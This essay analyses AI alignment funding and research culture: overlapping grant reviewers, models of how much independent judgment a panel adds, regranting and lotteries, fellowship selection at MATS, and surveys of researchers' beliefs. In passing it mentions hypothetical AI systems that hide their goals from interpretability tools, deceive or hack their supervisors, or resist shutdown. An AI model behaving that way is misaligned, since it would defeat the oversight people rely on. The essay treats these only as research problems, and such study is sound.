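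Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research and has about two people working on AI safety grants. At ARIA, a program director sets out a thesis and runs funding calls based on it, so one person's change of mind can redirect a program. This is roughly what happened when Dalrymple concluded that frontier models would soon do much of what ARIA had planned to fund.

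AISI runs the Alignment Project with governments, companies and charities. In 2026, the UK government announced over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). Anthropic, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also back the Alignment Project, and seven outside experts form its advisory board.

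Some people appear in more than one of these processes, or on both sides of a grant.

| Person | Role in choosing grants | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Alignment Project advisory board | Founder of LawZero; ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and Coefficient Giving support his agenda |
| Buck Shlegeris | Alignment Project advisory board | Head of Redwood Research, for which Coefficient Giving staff recommended over $70 million |
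| Nate Soares | SFF recommender in 2025; Lightcone Commons evaluator | President of MIRI, for which SFF recommended $1.6 million |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF recommender in 2025; Lightcone Commons evaluator | Writes a widely read newsletter on AI |
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the LTFF; Lightcone Commons evaluator | Runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also gives through Lightcone Commons |

SFF's recommenders also overlap from year to year. Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman had all served in the 2024 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

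Because their reviewers overlap, approval from two of these funders may partly reflect the same person's opinion. Overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, since the people best able to judge a proposal often run similar projects, and it is not evidence that anyone favored their own organization. SFF's main track, which included Soares, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the freedom track, which did not include him, recommended $1,561,000.

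### What another reviewer adds

Suppose each of n reviewers gives a score equal to a proposal's true quality plus an error. Each error has variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The average score then has error variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller panel of independent reviewers, whose number is

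n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

When reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can never raise that figure above 2. An eleventh would add less than 0.02. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the panel's would add 1.0, if the funder gives that person's score enough weight. A funder who wants better decisions should therefore look for such an outsider before adding similar reviewers.

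When several funders back the same organization, it can also seem to have received more scrutiny than it has. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Their agreement is strong support if each investigated separately, but weaker if some were reassured by the others' interest. SFF encourages some of this reliance. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists its recommenders' further picks so that other donors can act on them. This helps small donors who have no time to investigate, but it also spreads any mistakes the twelve recommenders make.

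Nobody seems to have measured ρ for alignment funders, but studies of ordinary scientific grants have measured how much reviewers agree, which is related. In *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and its author, and about half on which reviewers it got. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 medical applications and found no agreement about their quality. The applications were all fairly strong, which makes agreement harder to find.

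When reviewers do agree, the cause may be real quality, shared taste, or both. Suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.54. If quality explains all of it, their errors are independent and ten reviewers count as ten independent ones. But suppose quality accounts for 20% of the variation in scores, shared taste for 34%, and individual quirks for the other 46%. The scores still have a correlation of 0.54, but the errors have a correlation of 0.34/0.80, or about 0.43, so ten reviewers count as about two. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the original scores with how the research turned out. In alignment that could take many years, and for some agendas nobody knows what success would look like.

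Understaffed funders may be tempted to let AI models do some of the reviewing. If several funders used the same model, its errors would affect all of their decisions, and additional reviews from it would add little independent judgment.

### Whether shared funding narrows research

Unbiased reviewers can still fund a narrow set of proposals if they judge each one separately. Suppose a premise is true with probability 0.7. Proposals that rely on it each succeed with probability 0.5 if it is true and never if it is false, so each has an overall chance of 0.35. Other proposals do not need the premise and succeed with probability 0.3. A reviewer who always picks the more promising proposal will choose only the first kind. With five such grants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.68. Replacing two of them with proposals that do not need the premise raises that chance to 0.81.

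Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommends judging the value of a line of research partly by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example is MIRI's research, which was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Some of Coefficient Giving's recent choices point toward concentration. Most of its grants of over $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks have come in 2026, and it is encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more money. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, whom Arb Research lists among the people behind AISI's own alignment theory. That grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting good proposals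 so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

Other choices by Coefficient Giving are good evidence that it isn't simply paying for more of what AI companies already do. In 2025, it offered $40 million for technical work in 21 research areas. It supports agendas whose proponents think mainstream training is a mistake, including Scientist AI. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across longer timelines. Through its new Project Tailwind, it is looking for people to start new organizations.

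The spread of grants across 21 areas is weaker evidence about premises, because grants in all of them can assume that the main danger is one misaligned model. Researchers' concentration on that danger would look the same whether funders caused it or researchers chose it themselves. Rejected proposals would be the most useful evidence. If reviewers were rejecting most proposals that start from unfamiliar premises, funders would be narrowing the field. If researchers rarely submitted such proposals, the narrowing would begin earlier, when they choose their problems. Funders publish their grants much more often than their rejections. Habryka's platform gives every participating funder access to all applications and almost all evaluations, so its users could eventually check how often such proposals are submitted and how often they are rejected.

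### Separate budgets and regranting

A funder can reduce the effect of shared taste by giving each reviewer a budget to spend independently. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about an unusual proposal, independently of the others. The proposal has about a 1 in 800 chance of being funded if at least four reviewers must support it, and a 47% chance if any one of them can fund it alone. Letting reviewers fund proposals alone also lets through more bad proposals that one person has misjudged, so it suits small grants better than large ones.

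SFF's 2025 results suggest that its three tracks disagree. Of the 88 recommendations in its published list, 33 had support from only one track, and nine had support from all three. The research group PIBBSS got $12,000 from the main track and $1,002,000 from the freedom track. These differences may overstate the disagreement, since a track has less reason to fund an organization whose needs another is already meeting. Tallinn also decides how far to trust each recommender, so the tracks are not independent of him.

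About $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 money came as matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. One stated aim is to make organizations less dependent on SFF. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divides the process further by adding themed rounds alongside the main track, where six recommenders handle $10–20 million.

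Regranting goes further and gives individuals their own budgets. Manifund's regrantors make independent decisions, sometimes within days, and the platform publishes everything. Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, according to the bulletin. Lightcone Commons lets funders appoint "direct grantors" who can pay a project at once. If the next regular round also funds that project, the grantor gets the money back to spend again. This rewards grantors for finding projects that the regular evaluators will later like, so it encourages early discoveries more than lasting disagreement with those evaluators. Funders can correct for this by topping up the budgets of grantors whose unusual choices turn out well.

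Regranting has produced many small, fast grants. None of these programs has published a comparison of later results, so it is unknown whether regranting has produced better or more independent research. Regrantors who come from the same fellowships and online forums may make similar choices without consulting each other.

### Lotteries and government programs

Krakovna suggested that funders could filter proposals for quality and then draw lots among those that pass. Reviewers' taste would still affect the filter but not the final selection. Suppose 80 proposals start from familiar premises and 20 do not, and the filter passes 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. Drawing 15 winners from these 45 would fund 1.7 unfamiliar proposals on average. Reviewers who ranked all 45 and put the unfamiliar ones last would fund none. The lottery would also fund none if the filter had rejected all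 20.

None of the alignment funders' procedures described above includes a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one to award its Explorer Grants for unconventional medical research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) found that 63% of the applicants who answered its survey accepted the method for these grants and 25% opposed it. This shows that a lottery is workable, but not that it leads to better research. A fair test in alignment would fund some proposals by lottery and others by ranking, then have people who don't know how each proposal was chosen assess the results.

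Government programs can bring in reviewers from outside the field. Two national research funders managed the selection for another AI Security Institute (AISI) program, on protecting society and infrastructure from the effects of AI. AISI says that more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those 82, and 20 received grants. Reviewers from many disciplines are less likely to share the alignment field's assumptions, but they may also know less about its problems and prefer conventional projects.

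The Alignment Project is closer to the existing network because of its advisers and backers. But it reaches researchers in many disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science, and gives them computing resources and help from scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI). It began as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and grew as more backers joined. The February 2026 announcement promised a second round that summer. Applications are now closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Government money therefore diversifies funding, but researchers can't count on it for long projects.

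### Gifts from Anthropic's founders

Much larger sums may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (October 2026), after the company filed to go public. They have not committed all of this to AI safety, and its value will depend on the share price. Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible wave of new donations to its fields, though it doesn't know how much will arrive or when. This is one reason it is growing quickly now, since organizations need time to hire before they can spend more money well.

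The effect on independence depends on who chooses the grants. Suppose the founders gave $1 billion a year to the causes in the bulletin's table, on top of the amounts expected for 2026. If they set up one new funder with its own reviewers, the effective number of funders would rise from 2.6 to 3.5. If they gave it all through Coefficient Giving, the number would fall to 1.8, its 2025 level. Using Coefficient Giving is easier for a donor who wants to give quickly, because it already has about 70 people working on AI safety grants.

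Alignment funding would still depend on AI companies even with new reviewers. A fall in the value of those companies could reduce their own spending on alignment, gifts from Anthropic's founders, and giving by the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, all at the same time. Researchers who think Anthropic's approach to safety is mistaken might also have to ask its founders for money. The founders could lessen that problem by letting evaluators who disagree with them make the final decision on how to grant some of the money.

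## Shared training, forums and starting beliefs among researchers

The range of ideas in alignment research can narrow before anyone applies for a grant. Two researchers with different funders and methods can still make the same mistake if they took the same course, read the same forums and started from the same account of how AI might go wrong.

### From an introductory course to a job

The best-documented route into alignment research is MATS, a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, according to a MATS analysis (2026) that appears to be internal.

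Many applicants to MATS have already had some training. MATS refers newcomers to an introductory course by BlueDot Impact, the curriculum of ARENA, a machine-learning engineering boot camp, and research programs such as SPAR. People also move between these programs. One research manager at MATS changed careers after courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, and another has taught for BlueDot and mentored for SPAR.

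MATS lists alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, METR, LawZero, MIRI and Coefficient Giving, among others. One program has therefore trained people who work on mainstream methods, interpretability, non-agentic AI and theory, as well as people at the field's largest charitable funder. Thomas Larsen studied infra-Bayesianism on his own before joining MATS, where John Wentworth and Nate Soares mentored him. He is now a guest fund manager at the LTFF.

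Learning from the same mentor doesn't seem to make people choose the same method. Of the 13 alumni MATS profiles on its website, four worked with Evan Hubinger. One now leads a group that studies how networks develop during training, another leads Apollo Research, a third published a method for steering activations, and the fourth works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. MATS chose which alumni to profile, so these four may not be typical. The four may still share an idea of the problem. In an interview for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Hubinger called deception the main dangerous property to test for.

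MATS wants its fellows to disagree with their mentors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the program, calls for agendas with "decorrelated failure modes" in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo on how the field should grow. He sums up his advice on mentors as "Download, but don't defer," and cites fellows who published criticism of natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism, which their mentors were working on.

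Selection may still favor people with certain beliefs. The summer 2026 application asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score made at least one mentor's shortlist, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety experience applicants listed predicted almost nothing. Most of the gap between the top and bottom fifths arose before mentors saw the applications, and a high score may partly reflect good preparation. But the analysis recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen", and such a screen would admit fewer people who think the reference order is wrong.

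### Forums and co-authors

Between programs, researchers keep in touch mainly through LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four channels through which the field develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of a monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

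Posting on a forum is faster than publishing in a journal, and anyone can reply. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Two people FAR.AI interviewed wanted more contact with universities because forum posts usually get less peer review.

The largest co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), measures how separate AI safety is from the neighboring field of AI ethics. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

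In the same study, the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and does not compare alignment agendas with one another. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although the papers listed in the Shallow Review would be a good place to start.

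### What researchers believe

AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024, recruiting nearly all of them through LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory, a category that included provably safe designs.

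Other groups have given similar answers. When FAR.AI interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, they most often named interpretability as the most promising direction (six people), followed by behavioral evaluations (four). In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This preference for work that relies on behavioral tests could make the agendas more dependent on one another.

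Researchers disagree much more about how large the danger is and where it comes from. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before an invitation-only summit in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward less work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more.

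Seven of FAR.AI's interviewees at least partly accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI, and two rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different.

They also disagreed about theory. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected that neither infra-Bayesianism nor Wentworth's work would help with safety. Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier theoretical research, saying there were no capable models to experiment on at the time, but he thought the best work was now empirical.

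People also disagree about interpretability. In 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on AI and the welfare of sentient beings, 84% of voters from the wider community agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split, according to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*. The panel included many specialists in animal welfare or extreme suffering, so its votes are weak evidence of what interpretability researchers as a group believe.

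These surveys mostly pool everyone's answers, so the agendas' own publications are a better guide to how their supporters differ. Bengio, Dalrymple, Thornley and Hubinger all worry about a capable AI that has the wrong goals and may hide them. They disagree about what people could rely on instead of its good behavior. Hubinger would rely on the network's internals, Dalrymple on a proof about the AI's actions, Bengio on a training objective that gives the AI no reason to have goals, and Thornley on a preference that keeps it from resisting shutdown.

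The samples probably exaggerate how much researchers agree. FAR.AI's interviewer could not get anyone from MIRI to take part. A commenter on the summit survey complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos that promoted certain priorities, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organizer agreed that the group was selected, but replied that attendees' votes had largely determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

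### Which problems the agendas address

The Shallow Review provides evidence that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Its compilers tagged each agenda with the core alignment problems it would affect if it succeeded, using a list of 13. Some of the counts from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety are:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalize wrongly to new situations | 29 |
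| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe takes plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

The compilers assigned 128 tags, and the three most common problems account for 79 of them, or 62%. This suggests a common view that the danger is a single powerful system with the wrong goals, but it does not show that the agendas share a solution. An interpretability researcher and a decision theorist could both work on goals that generalize wrongly and fail for unrelated reasons.

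The frame also comes partly from the list, which one researcher wrote. Dalrymple published it in August 2023 as *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, and explained how his own program, if feasible, would deal with each problem. The review's website calls the list noncanonical and says it reflects one "orthodox" view. Someone who started from AI's effects on institutions would have written a different list, and the same agendas might then look less alike.

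The tags are also the compilers' "best guess", according to *Methodology*. The zero in the last row is probably too low, because Dalrymple wrote the list to show how his program would handle every problem on it, including overly complex plans. A gatekeeper that checks a proof is a fairly direct response to a plan nobody can follow. The zero therefore means only that the compilers did not associate any agenda with this problem, not that nobody works on it.

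### Why a field should divide its effort

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why agreement about which approach is best can be bad for a field even if everyone is right. Suppose that ten researchers each choose one of two approaches. With n people, the first succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each extra person helps less than the one before.

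| People on the first and second approach | Chance of at least one success if the two are independent | Chance if the second can succeed only when the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

If everyone joins the approach with the better odds, all ten researchers work on the first and none on the second. Kitcher pointed out that the desire for credit can prevent this. If the members of a successful group split the credit equally, seven people end up on the first approach and three on the second, because nobody could then expect more credit by switching. The field does almost as well as it could, although nobody was trying to help the field. But dividing the effort achieves nothing if the second approach depends on the first, as the right-hand column shows.

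Critics reply that researchers know much less than this model requires. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg showed in 2011 that the division of labor gets worse when scientists can see only what some of their colleagues are doing, or disagree about each approach's chances. In alignment, nobody can yet tell which approach will work on a superintelligence either, so researchers get credit for results that other people can recognize now. Berg and colleagues suspect that this is why their respondents favored evaluations and interpretability, where they can make "more direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress". AE Studio has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the incentives. If it is right, ambition leads alignment researchers to crowd into the same approaches instead of spreading out as they do in Kitcher's model.

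### How shared results can end a line of research too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers don't know which approach is better and learn from one another's results. His best-known example is the correct theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the theory for about 30 years after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs.

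A small version of his model has an established method that succeeds in 50% of trials and a new one that succeeds in 60%. Three researchers know only that the new method's success rate is either 60% or 40%, and each starts out 55% confident that it is 60%. Each round, every researcher whose confidence is above 50% runs one trial of the new method. A success multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a failure divides them by 1.5. A researcher whose confidence falls to 50% or below returns to the established method and learns nothing more about the new one.

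If the researchers work separately, one whose first trial fails drops to 45% confidence and quits. Each researcher eventually quits with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so all three quit with probability (2/3)³, or 30%. If they share every result, they always have the same confidence and quit together. They have a 35% chance of quitting after the first round, which happens if at least two of the three trials fail, and a 54% chance of quitting eventually.

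| Arrangement | Chance that somebody keeps using the better method | Chance that a given researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Three work separately | 70% | 33% |
| Three share all results | 46% | 46% |
| Three share all results, and one starts 80% confident | 80% | 80% |

Sharing helps the average researcher but makes it less likely that anybody keeps working on the better method. For alignment, the second effect may matter more, since one working method might be enough if its supporters can later convince everyone else. The last row shows Zollman's other remedy, having some stubborn people. The confident researcher quits only after four more failures than successes, and by continuing often produces the evidence that brings the others back. If the new method is bad, though, this researcher working alone would spend an average of 20 trials on it, compared with 5 for someone who started at 55%.

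Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that sharing does harm only in a narrow range of cases, with few researchers, little data and small differences between the methods. Alignment may fall in that range, since many agendas have only a few people and produce ambiguous results. But everybody in the model can recognize a success, and the model leaves out some benefits of forums, such as bringing an unusual idea to the few people who would work on it.

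Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize fundamental work on sparse autoencoders is the kind of event the model describes. The team published its disappointing results, and other groups could read them and stop too. That would save effort if the method is a dead end, but it would end useful work too early if the method needed a few more years. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's history, shows several research directions becoming inactive, but it cannot show which of them should have been abandoned.

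### Evidence or contact

Researchers might also agree because the evidence supports their shared view. Wentworth has argued that people who stay in the field longer tend to converge because they keep running into the same bottlenecks. He gives the example of himself, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who started from very different directions and all ended up studying how minds form concepts. If he is right, telling some researchers to work on something else for variety would waste their effort. But the three had also been reading one another's work for years, so they may have converged because of shared bottlenecks or because they influenced one another.

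Studies of people outside the field are ambiguous in the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources. The experts least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned about safety. The arguments may have persuaded experts who encountered them, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to read about the subject.

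*Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* comes closer to showing that contact changes beliefs. Vael Gates talked with the researchers about risks from advanced AI, and five or six months later 51% of them said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The study had no comparison group, and the effect could have come from good arguments rather than social pressure.

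One result from AE Studio's survey counts against simple conformity. Respondents accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues favored, but wrongly believed that most colleagues expected AGI within five years. Most respondents did not expect that themselves, so they had not adopted what they thought was the common view.

A better test would give engineers, biologists and economists the same experimental results before they have had much contact with alignment research, leaving out the authors' names and the forum discussion. It would then ask them which agendas look promising and what would make each one fail. If they mostly agreed with alignment researchers, the evidence would be the more likely explanation, but if they agreed only after a course or a fellowship, contact with the field would be more likely. The organizers would have to choose the results carefully, since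 a one-sided selection could produce agreement by itself.

MATS could run a cheaper test because it already has each applicant's ranking of AI risks. In summer 2026 it put about 63 people on a waiting list. A year later, it could ask the fellows and the waitlisted applicants who were never admitted to rank the risks again. If only the fellows had moved toward the reference order, the program would probably be the cause. Some waitlisted applicants would join similar programs, which would make any effect look smaller.

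### Programs that recruit outsiders

More than 55% of AE Studio's respondents thought that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and a few programs have tried to make it so. In 2022, the start-up Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month incubator for people with unusual ideas. Its organizer, Adam Shimi, thought the field needed many more conceptual approaches. Conjecture ran it only once, and none of the participants' ideas seems to have grown into a large agenda. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, a small group that works on agent foundations, so Refine did add a researcher with new ideas to that existing agenda.

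PIBBSS has lasted longer. Since 2022, it has paired alignment mentors with researchers who study intelligent behavior in fields such as biology, physics, economics and law. Its clearest success is work by the neuroscientist Adam Shai, the physicist Paul Riechers and colleagues, which Shai continued as a PIBBSS affiliate. They used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an ideal observer must remember to predict a process, to calculate what geometric pattern a small language model's activations should form. They then looked inside the model and found that pattern. Predicting a network's internals without relying on labels for its behavior is unusual in interpretability. So far the method works best on artificial data from a known process.

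People recruited into alignment research for their different training soon learn the field's usual account of the problem from its mentors, because the field's programs are linked. MATS now lists computational mechanics among the agendas its fellows have helped develop, and recommends PIBBSS to people who want to strengthen their applications. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, co-founded PIBBSS. These links also help good ideas spread.

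An outsider may contribute most by questioning that account. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist whom FAR.AI interviewed, objected to treating human values as a fixed list for an AI to learn. She argued that norms arise from people's interactions and keep changing, so an AI must be able to work out which rules people currently follow. During the pandemic, for example, signs telling people to wear masks often stayed up after everyone had stopped obeying them. If she is right, the 24 agendas tagged with the difficulty of specifying human values may share a mistaken premise that more researchers with the usual training would be unlikely to notice.
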